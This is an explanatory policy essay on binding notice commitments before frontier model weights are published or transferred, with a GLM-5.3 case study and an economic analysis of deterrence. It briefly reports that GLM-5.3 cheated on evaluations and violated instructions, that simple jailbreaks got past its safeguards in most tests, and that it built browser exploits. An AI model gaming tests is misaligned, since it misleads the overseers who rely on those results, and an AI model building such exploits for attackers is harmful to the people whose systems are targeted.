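# Enforceable commitments to give notice before frontier AI model weights are released or transferred

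## What is a notice commitment for model weights?

A notice commitment for model weights is a promise or legal duty to tell a named party, a set time in advance, that a developer is going to publish an AI model's weights or hand them to someone else. The weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and whoever holds them can run and change the model. Copying them costs almost nothing, and nobody can take them back once they are on the open internet. Governments and security teams therefore have to make any preparations before the release, and notice gives them time to do so.

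Developers have begun to set their own rules for publishing model weights. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, known for its downloadable models, issued a policy on when it will publish the weights of future models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Press accounts of the policy do not mention any promise to notify anyone outside the company before a release.

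### Weights and hosted access

A model's weights are the numerical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output, and training sets their values. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, points out that architecture and training data matter too. But the weights hold the results of training, and adapting a trained model takes far less money and skill than training a new one.

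Most users reach the model through a hosted service, either a website or an API (application programming interface, a connection through which other software sends requests). The weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can watch for abuse, close an account or add a filter. OpenAI told NTIA that this arrangement had let it keep mitigating risks it discovered after launch, often in ways that would have been impossible if it had released the weights.

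Someone who holds a model's weights can use the model without the developer's cooperation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable models, based on 2024 work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater customisability, local adaptation and use, and the developer's inability either to withdraw access or to monitor use. A holder can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. DeepSeek's policy distinguishes between hosting a model and releasing its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model by website or API does not authorise publication of its weights.

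### What counts as frontier

A notice duty that covered every model would overwhelm recipients with notices about harmless ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, covers only open models whose capabilities in risky domains approach or match the current frontier. This scope leaves open how to measure whether a model approaches the frontier.

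DeepSeek assigns its models to tiers by comparing them with other models, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. An L2 model equals or beats that model, and an L3 model at least matches the best models that companies offer only through controlled channels. DeepSeek compares models separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Comparing them area by area seems right. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's closed frontier model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk.

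The boundary between L1 and L2 seems most useful for notice commitments. A definition based on the best closed model would miss most open-weight releases, because open models trail closed ones by an estimated few months to a year. A definition based on the strongest open-weight model covers any release that makes a more dangerous capability freely available than before, as well as closed flagship models when their developers give copies to others.

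A notice commitment triggered by capability tests depends on someone running the tests, and under DeepSeek's policy that is DeepSeek. Regulators often use the computing power spent on training as a stand-in for capability (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). Outsiders can probably check computing power more easily than test results, but it is only an indirect guide to what a model can do. Parameter count is also a poor guide. NTIA's report concentrated on models with at least 10 billion parameters, but acknowledged that people make abusive sexual imagery with much smaller ones.

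### Release, transfer, sale and theft

An open-weight release is the publication of weights so that anyone can download them. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo a release, as Tse and colleagues point out. Deleting the file from Hugging Face, the main Western platform for such models, does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control, so there was no single platform that could be asked to remove it.

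A private transfer gives a copy of the weights to a particular recipient, such as a customer, a cloud host, a foreign data centre, a government or a buyer. NTIA describes one form, sharing weights with vetted researchers. Unlike a release, which everyone can see, a private transfer may leave no public trace, so a failure to give notice could stay hidden for years. Renting servers abroad is a borderline case because the developer puts its weights on someone else's machines. Whether this deserves notice depends on whether the host could copy them.

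When one company buys another, control of the model weights can change without anyone copying or moving them. A duty to give notice only when weights are copied would not cover the sale, and a buyer who never signed the commitment might deny being bound by it.

A developer cannot give notice before its weights are stolen; it can only promise to guard them and to report a loss quickly. Theft has consequences similar to those of a release. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), developers are equally unable to shut down systems that others build from published or leaked weights. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The exception for theft leaves a loophole, because a developer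 that wanted to publish early could let the weights leak and call it theft.

### Why publication is different

Economists call goods such as street lighting non-rival, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can in practice stop others from using them.

Model weights are non-rival from the day training ends, because a developer that gives away a copy still has the original. The chips needed to run them are rival, and Tse and colleagues note that serving or fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Publication makes the weights non-excludable as well. While they are secret, the developer decides who may use the model and on what terms. Each private transfer weakens that control a little, since it adds a holder who could publish the weights. An open release ends it, exposing the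 model to every kind of user "with no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others", in the words of Tse and colleagues. This loss of control also makes any later penalty less effective.

The words "in practice" matter in the definition because large, heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where NTIA suggests that legal demands to take a model down are more effective. Such takedowns limit some uses of the weights but do not make the weights secret again. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes an AI reporter who says that published weights spread around the world in "minutes".

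### The parts of a commitment

A notice commitment has to bind the developer and everyone who later receives a private copy of the weights. If it bound only the developer, a recipient could publish the weights without notice.

Deciding who should receive the notice is harder. Belfield's paper is about information that companies could share before training starts, but much of its reasoning also applies to notice before release. Belfield separates what the public should know from what only "trusted actors" such as home governments should know. Rival developers could also receive notice, but Belfield thinks that privately telling a select group of competitors about one's plans might raise competition-law concerns, whereas telling the public or a government should not.

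The trigger for notice could be the decision to release or the release itself. Outsiders cannot see a decision, and companies change their minds, so it is simpler to count back from the release and prohibit it unless the notice has been on file for the whole period. One possible model for the length of that period is the 90 days or so that security researchers often give a vendor before they publish a software flaw. A 2026 US order on frontier AI reportedly also had a 90-day period until lobbying weakened it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

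Belfield's list is a good start for the content of a notice. It includes dates, computing power, expected capabilities, security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. Because the model already exists before a release, the developer can supply test results instead of expected capabilities. The useful results come from tests without the filters that run on the company's servers, because those filters do not come with the weights. DeepSeek says it will test that way. Tse and colleagues go further and treat testing after hostile fine-tuning as necessary before open release. For a private transfer, the notice also has to name the recipient.

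One reason to notify a government privately is that a competitor that knows a release date may hurry its own launch. Another is that details of a coming transfer could help someone steal the weights. But private notice does not let the wider public prepare, and Belfield counts schools, universities and job centres among those who would benefit from early warning.

The last part is the standstill, a duty not to release or transfer the weights until the notice period has ended. A promise of 30 days' notice already implies this duty, since publishing on the tenth day would break the promise. But some reporting duties set no interval. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that developers report qualifying models to a government database "before public deployment", and on that wording alone a company could report a model and publish it the same day. An explicit standstill also gives the other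 party something to enforce while the weights are still secret and enforcement can still help.

### Consultation, testing and licensing

A notice commitment leaves the decision to release or transfer weights with the developer. A consultation commitment also requires the developer to hear the other party's views before deciding. The two differ little in practice when the other party is a government whose requests can influence the developer even without a formal role in the decision. Chatham House notes, for example, that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request.

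Unlike government testing, notice requires only information about the model, not access to it. In July 2026, Anthropic argued for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said it was not seeking a ban on open weights. The existing US review is voluntary and reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

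Licensing means that a release or transfer needs permission. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* considers licences for firms that receive weights, among other restrictions. The chapter also gives the main objections: restrictions could slow safety research, drive talent and investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries did not follow. Licensing differs from notice with a standstill when the authority never replies, because a developer who needs a licence has to keep waiting, while one who has given notice may go ahead when the standstill period runs out.

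Some schemes fall in between. UA.News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 that a regulator should be able to ban the release of a model that testing shows to be too dangerous. DeepSeek has something like an internal licence. Liu describes a committee of at least seven members, drawn from the company's own departments, that must approve any publication of weights at L2 or above. A notice commitment requires much less than any of these, so two governments that would never submit their companies to each other's licensing might still agree to exchange notices.

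### The nearest existing proposals

Nobody appears to have proposed a stand-alone, enforceable notice commitment for weights. The idea has to be assembled from related proposals.

*AI Model Registries* comes closest to the legal part of a notice commitment, because it describes a duty to report and a government body to receive the report. Most of the ideas about a notice's content and confidentiality come from Belfield. DeepSeek's policy addresses the threshold, as does *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

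Tse and colleagues recommend staged release, in which access widens step by step, and cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then the company offered broader access and an API, and it published the weights last. Some outsiders therefore had early access, but the account mentions no fixed interval and no party entitled to be told the release date.

Two further proposals bear on enforcement. In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper suggest a US–China technical working group that could lead to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. Their proposal includes no duty to give notice, but such a group would be a natural place to exchange notices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American developers from antitrust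 law if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluation. Although the aim is more open releases, a public schedule would serve as a kind of standing notice, and a company that broke its word could lose the antitrust protection, which would be a kind of penalty.

### An illustrative clause

The illustrative clause below combines the parts. No company or government has adopted it, and the 30-day period is a placeholder.

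> The Developer shall give the Notified Party written notice at least 30 days before it publishes the weights of a Covered Model, gives anyone else a copy or the means to make one, or comes under new ownership. A Covered Model is one that, when tested without server-side safeguards, at least matches the strongest open-weight model in cyber, chemical or biological capability. The notice shall state the planned date, the means of release or transfer, the test results, and the identity and location of any recipient or new owner. The Notified Party shall keep the notice confidential until the release, transfer or change of ownership, but may use it to prepare defences. The Developer shall not proceed until the 30 days have ended, but needs no permission after that. Anyone who receives the weights privately, and any new owner, shall first accept this clause. The Developer shall report any theft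 of the weights within three days of discovering it, and bears the burden of proving the theft.

The Notified Party could be a home government, a foreign government or an independent body. The phrase "the means to make one" excludes a cloud host that stores the weights in a form it cannot read or copy.

Four means might hold a developer to such a clause. Reputation works if customers, partners and regulators trust the developer less after learning of a breach. A contract gives the Notified Party a claim in court, or against a bond, which is money the developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the clause. Technical controls keep the weights locked until the notice period ends, for instance by holding the decryption key inside a secure chip. Reciprocal sanctions let one party to a mutual commitment penalize another that breaks it, such as by withholding its own notices.

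## What can notice achieve, and how much is needed?

The 30 days' notice in the clause above is useful only if recipients can act on it. They can test the model, repair software that it could attack, prepare to watch for misuse, ask the developer to wait, or object to the release. Some of this work takes days, but some may take years.

### What recipients can do with the time

A government can test a model before its release if the developer provides access along with the notice. A recent assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, gives a rough idea of how long testing takes. Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July.

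Watching for misuse is difficult once the weights are public, because nobody can observe every copy. Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect signs, including altered versions of the model on public platforms and abuse of similar hosted models, which hints at what people are doing with downloaded ones. A platform such as Hugging Face could use the notice period to decide which altered versions it will take down and who will look for them. That probably takes days or weeks, but the platform needs to be ready when the weights are released. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that several developers put out modified versions of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

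Repairing software takes longer. Someone has to find a flaw, confirm it and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write a fix that users then have to install. Anthropic has been using its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, as far as the company knew (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports were recent, so that share should rise. But outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had flagged.

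A recipient can also ask for a delay or object. Under a notice commitment the developer can refuse, so the recipient needs evidence to persuade it. If testing takes three weeks, a two-week notice period ends before the testers have their results. A 30-day period, the maximum under the voluntary US review, leaves about a week to argue the case.

If each defence blocks a different route of attack, notice needs to be long enough to prepare the slowest one, because attackers can use whichever route is still open. A hospital gains little from Hugging Face's readiness to remove altered models if an attacker can get in through an unpatched server. Where two defences cover the same attack, the quicker one may be enough. Shorter notice still helps, because every flaw that maintainers fix before the release is one fewer to exploit afterwards. But if the notice period is much shorter than the repair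 time, maintainers will make most of their repairs after attackers have the model.

### The GLM-5.3 release

Z.ai gave the public two weeks' warning before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights while it tested and strengthened its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI*, 2026). Z.ai had made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, partly on practice cyber tasks, and wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the developer reported that the score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

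Z.ai staged the release, beginning with selected security partners. Staging lets a developer and outside defenders watch what happens as access widens. Axios describes access during the two weeks as limited to the partners, but My Big Plunge reports that Z.ai's coding products and API offered the model from the start. If My Big Plunge is right, outside researchers could have begun testing the hosted version on 14 August. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws if their maintainers wanted it.

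Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, under its own licence. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3* both that the announced date had passed and that the company shipped as announced. The dates support the second statement, since TechNode (2026) and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* both reported a two-week wait, and 28 August is exactly two weeks after the announcement. None of these accounts gives an earlier date that Z.ai missed. The company therefore kept a promise that nobody could have enforced, although a promise to wait two weeks is fairly easy to keep.

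It is less clear what the company did with the time. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that the company released the weights only once safety evaluations were complete. Yet Z.ai had announced the length of the wait before its partners had finished, and then kept to it exactly. The evaluations may have happened to finish on schedule, or Z.ai may have kept to the schedule regardless. Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved, and that seems right.

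Z.ai's count of software flaws better shows how much work remained. At the announcement, the company listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and had publicly disclosed 53 of them, about 2%. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning that the finders keep the details secret while maintainers prepare a fix. GLM-5.3 did not find all of these by itself. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, which describes the company's register as of 18 August, a firm called Clouditera Security had submitted 56% of the entries. The register listed 1,097 of the flaws as critical or high, though My Big Plunge describes them as medium to high.

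Two weeks could not have changed these numbers much. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic knew of 97 fixes to flaws it had reported. That count grew by 532 over the next 164 days, or about 45 every two weeks. At that pace, maintainers would need about 11 months to fix the critical and high-severity flaws on Z.ai's list. The comparison is loose because the projects differ and some of the embargoed flaws may already have had fixes. It also treats all flaws alike, whereas maintainers who know that a release is coming can fix the worst flaws in the most widely used software first. Two weeks may be enough for a few of those.

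### Tests after the release

On 29 September, a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Anthropic released its own tests of the model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that Anthropic was considering a stock-market listing at the time. Anthropic had reasons to find an open competitor dangerous, so the design of the tests matters.

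Anthropic ran the tests in isolated environments rather than on live systems. In the first, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build a complete attack on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56 of 410, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. The second test was Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot repeat it. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2.

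The company's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session of about a day, with less than an hour of human attention, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights Z.ai had published on 27 August, built an attack from two publicly known flaws in eight hours for $20.40. These are single demonstrations and give no success rate, but they suggest that an attacker with the weights may need a day to develop an attack that takes maintainers months to address.

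Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. This difference is partly due to the design of the comparison, since outsiders cannot alter a closed model's weights. The main lesson for notice is that two more weeks of safety work on the model provided little lasting protection. A developer would probably do more good by using that time to help others prepare.

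CAISI, which does not sell models, supports the main finding on capability. Kumari reports that on 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then and put it about four months behind the US frontier. In separate tests, Irregular also found that the model could carry out multistage attacks, though Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model violated instructions in some evaluations. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the release. If it had received the weights on the day of the announcement and worked at the same speed, it would still have finished about a week too late to object.

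How much the release helped attackers is a separate question. Cornelißen notes that the full model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes and that even the most compressed version needs 217. He argues that anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could already have paid for a hosted model. That is a fair point about cost, although the Flash model is less than half the size. But a hosted provider can close an abuser's account, and nobody can do that to someone who runs the weights privately.

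### How long is long enough?

Defenders have some warning even without notice, because open models have trailed closed ones. When defenders see what the best closed model can do, they can expect a downloadable model to do the same some months later. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag for cyber tasks. AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched those that performed alike, and counted the months between their release dates.

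On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran both kinds of model on simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on the networks as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Together, the two sets of results give a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

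AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders, and it is far longer than the two weeks' notice that Z.ai gave. Notice still matters, because only people with access to the strongest closed models can use the lag to look for flaws, and nobody knows in advance how long it will last. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and another closed model made in April 2026. Six weeks after that warning, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview on the Chrome test. If an open-weight developer reached a dangerous capability first, there would be no lag, and notice would be the only warning.

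Notice periods can also be compared with the customary 90 days for disclosing software flaws. Stanley (2026), who coordinates flaw reports for large open-source projects, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his projects treat 90 days as a maximum. There would be some logic to requiring the same length of notice, because a flaw reported on the first day would reach its disclosure deadline before the weights came out. Z.ai's two weeks covered less than a sixth of that period.

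Stanley doubts that the old periods still work, though. He describes his projects' processes as "bursting at the seams" under the volume of reports. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* quotes an earlier message in which he was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. If rediscovery is that easy, attackers with other capable models may find the same flaws during the notice period, and a longer period protects less than it seems to. Adding maintainers or giving them more money might then help more than extending the period.

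Biology is a much harder case. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He had in mind Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the introduction of COVID-19 vaccines. Amodei's worry is not a measurement, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. But if he is even roughly right, no plausible notice period is long enough. A wait of several years would be close to a ban, since the model would be obsolete by the time its developer could publish it.

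This suggests different notice periods for different risks. About 30 days seems the minimum a government needs to test a model and object, and 90 days would let maintainers deal with many of the worst software flaws. For a model with serious biological capability, notice can only give a government time to find the danger and try to stop the release, because defences would take too long to build. If the developer refuses to stop, the government needs some power beyond notice.

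A developer could start the notice period during training by announcing a planned release date, then send the test results later. This would shorten the delay for users. Evaluators would still need the finished model for their three weeks, so an early announcement would help them less than it would help maintainers and platforms.

### The case against notice

Any standstill delays people who want the weights for good reasons. The value of open weights was publicly disputed in July 2026, after reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. By Amodei's account, the letter argued that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he agreed with much of it.

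He disagreed with the letter's claims, as he read them, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted tests before release to settle it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is relevant to both sides of the disagreement. Tse and colleagues cite it for the point that defenders can adapt open models and run them on their own machines, which speeds up their response and makes them less dependent on a few closed providers. They also cite it on opening access gradually. The two ideas fit together if defenders are among the first to get access.

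There is good evidence that some defenders need open weights. When Hugging Face tried to use AI to investigate a breach in which OpenAI's models took part, the guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Cornelißen mentions a software maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in his own code. Price also matters, especially to volunteers. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

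A standstill would not have taken GLM-5.2 away from Hugging Face, however, because its weights were already public. During a notice period, defenders lose only the new model's improvement over the old one. That loss was real with GLM-5.3, which was a large improvement, but it lasted two weeks, and the developer could have reduced it by giving more defenders early access. A 90-day wait would be harder to justify without early access. But someone has to choose whom to trust with it, and small projects and foreign researchers are easy to leave out.

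The effect on competition may be the more serious objection. If open models trail closed ones by four months and closed developers keep their present pace, a 90-day standstill would increase the lag to seven months. Companies that sell only hosted access would face no such delay if the duty covered only releases and transfers of weights. Some people have already accused Anthropic of attacking open weights to protect its business, and a long notice period would strengthen their argument. The threshold in the illustrative clause would limit the harm to competition by exempting most start-ups and universities. Requiring closed developers to give notice before launching comparable hosted models would reduce the harm further, but that goes well beyond a commitment about weights.

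Thieves might also learn from a notice what to steal and when. This risk seems modest for an open release, because a thief gains only a few weeks' lead over everyone else, though that lead could help someone attack before maintainers finish their repairs. The risk is greater for a private transfer, because the weights are supposed to stay secret afterwards and the notice names the recipient, whose security may be weaker than the developer's. It makes sense to announce open releases publicly, so that maintainers everywhere can prepare, and to keep notices of private transfers confidential.

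## Why is a broken commitment hard to punish?

Notice helps defenders only if the developer gives it and then waits. Courts and governments usually respond to a broken promise by making the offender restore what it took or by cutting it off from something it wants. Both responses are much weaker when the promise concerns model weights, because weights can be copied.

### What a penalty cannot undo

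A court cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. NTIA therefore expects restrictions to work best on models that developers have not yet widely released. A court can award damages, which may compensate the party that should have received notice, but damages do not protect a hospital whose software is still unpatched when attackers get the model.

A court could block a release beforehand with an injunction. But the party owed notice has to learn of the plan in time to ask for one, and it would usually learn from the notice itself. If the developer gives notice and then prepares to publish early, that party has a chance to go to court, but without notice it depends on a warning from an employee or business partner.

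Barring a developer from its own model would not punish it for breaking a commitment, because it still has the original and can download a public copy like anyone else. In other settings, exclusion is often an easy punishment. For example, a club can bar a member who breaks its rules, and an electricity company can disconnect a customer who does not pay.

Other companies and researchers may also be unwilling to punish the developer, for example through a boycott, because they can benefit from the breach. In a submission to NTIA, the software platform GitHub (2024) called open-source software a public good and argued that openly available weights bring similar benefits. A start-up that gets a free model a month early has little reason to object. If notice would have led a government to prevent the release, the start-up has a model it would never otherwise have had.

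GitHub also argued that most material on the internet stays obscure, and that weights become widely available only when people find them and share them through platforms. Fast removal could therefore limit the spread of a little-known model. It would probably do less to limit the spread of a frontier model, which attracts attention at once, and the people with the worst intentions may search hardest for copies.

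### When a self-interested developer keeps its word

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Applied to a notice commitment, this reasoning gives a simple condition. A developer that cares only about its own returns keeps its word when

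p(F + R) ≥ G

Here G is the developer's gain from the breach, and p is the chance that someone detects the breach, attributes it to the developer and punishes it. F is the penalty, and R is the value of the future cooperation that the developer would lose. The left side is the expected loss from a breach. R is multiplied by p because partners cannot withdraw over a breach they never hear of. The condition also assumes the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that a 10% chance of losing $100 million matters as much to it as a certain loss of $10 million.

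G is usually only the benefit of publishing sooner, such as getting ahead of a rival, because a developer that keeps its word can still publish after 30 days. G is larger if notice might have prompted a government to use some other power to prevent the release. If a government might have prevented a private transfer in this way, G could be the value of the whole deal.

Suppose G is $50 million and R is $20 million. These figures and those in the table are illustrative. Amounts in the table are rounded and in millions of dollars.

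| Chance of detection, attribution and punishment (p) | Total loss needed (F + R) | Penalty needed (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 56 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 980 |

At p = 0.9, the total loss must be at least 50 divided by 0.9, or about 56. Lost cooperation accounts for 20 of that, so the penalty must be at least about 36. At p = 0.2, the penalty must be at least 230, more than six times as much for the same breach.

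A breach is punished only if it is detected and attributed first, so the chance of punishment, p, is the product of three chances. When a company publishes weights under its own name, everyone can see what happened and who did it, so p is roughly the chance that someone acts. A secret transfer might have a 50% chance of being detected, an 80% chance of being attributed if detected, and a 50% chance of being punished if attributed, which gives a p of 0.2.

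A government could try to make up for a low probability of punishment with a very large fine. Raising the fine set in law costs little, whereas in Becker's model, convicting a larger share of offenders requires more spending on police, courts and equipment. But Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects offending more than its severity does. That view concerns ordinary crime, and a company with lawyers and accountants may weigh the two more evenly. A more serious problem is that the developer may be unable to pay a very large fine.

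### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they cannot pay the full amount a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why this weakens deterrence. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

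The same limit applies to F. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $100 million. At p = 0.9, it can afford the necessary penalty of 36, so the threat can work. At p = 0.2, the penalty would have to be 230, but the developer can lose only 100 in assets and 20 in future cooperation. Its expected loss is therefore 24, well below its gain of 50, and raising the fine to a billion dollars would not change that. The threat can deter this developer only if p is about 0.42 or higher.

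A failing firm is even harder to deter. If it has $10 million left and expects to close within the year, R is close to zero and the most it can lose is $10 million, even if punishment is certain. It may also have more to gain than a healthy firm, because a striking early release could attract a buyer or new investors. A rich company could put itself in a similar position by having a subsidiary with few assets hold and publish the weights, unless the commitment also binds the parent.

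Shavell's comparison of two liability rules is more encouraging for notice. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they failed to take proper care. The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive because taking care removes the liability entirely, so it can lead people to be careful even when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause.

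A penalty for failing to give notice resembles the negligence rule, since a developer that gives notice and waits owes nothing. If the law instead made developers liable for everything others did with their weights, waiting 30 days would only somewhat reduce a developer's expected liability. A fairly poor developer might therefore obey a notice rule even though it would largely ignore general liability for misuse, provided it had enough assets for the penalty to matter.

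Governments can also bar firms that cannot pay from taking part in a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements may improve decisions about risk but may also exclude parties with few assets. Among AI developers, these parties could include universities and start-ups. Requiring a bond would have a similar drawback.

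### Harm to outsiders

The condition leaves out the harm that early publication does to other people. If the expected cost of a breach is 49 and the gain is 50, a purely self-interested developer publishes early, whether the attacks that follow cost their victims nothing or $5 billion. Economists call this harm an external cost because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. Becker counts crimes among the activities that create such costs and measures a crime's net damage to society as the harm minus the offender's gain.

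A penalty can make the developer take the harm into account. Friedman (1981) quotes a rule from the legal scholar Richard Posner, under which the best penalty equals the social cost of the act divided by the probability that the penalty is imposed. If early publication causes $500 million in harm, the rule gives a penalty of about $556 million at p = 0.9 and $2.5 billion at p = 0.2. These amounts are much larger than 36 and 230 because they are based on the victims' losses. An advantage of this rule is that the government does not need to know the developer's gain, which the developer has every reason to understate.

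The government needs an estimate of the harm, which may be impossible to get for model weights. Even if investigators knew that an attacker had used the model, they would have to work out whether the attack depended on getting it 30 days early, or whether another model would have worked as well. A fixed sum or a share of revenue would be easier to apply, but would bear little relation to the harm.

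Some developers care about harm to outsiders, so they gain less from a breach. Z.ai kept to its two-week wait for GLM-5.3 although nobody could have enforced it. A penalty matters more for developers that would otherwise publish as soon as doing so benefited them.

### Hidden transfers and further copies

A private transfer is much easier to hide than a public release, because the developer and the recipient may both want to keep it secret. The developer still has its own copy afterwards, so an inspector who checks its servers will find nothing missing. The party owed notice may learn of the transfer only if an employee talks, an audit turns up records, or the weights appear somewhere they should not be.

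Meanwhile the recipient can send copies of the weights to others, such as a contractor or a foreign subsidiary, who could pass them on again. The illustrative clause requires each recipient to accept the same duties, but that promise must also be enforced, against a party the developer may never have met. Even public licence terms are hard to enforce once others have the weights. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

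The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If a developer gives copies to 20 organisations and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking its copy within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A leak is also harder to trace, because any of the 20 organisations or the developer could be the source. If the copies are identical, each organisation faces a lower p than if it were the only recipient. Developers can mark each copy to help trace a leak, although Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat such marks with some effort.

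### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

In two well-known leaks of restricted model weights, the recipients had accepted limits on who could have the weights, and someone ignored those limits. Both leaks are old by AI standards, and neither involved a notice commitment.

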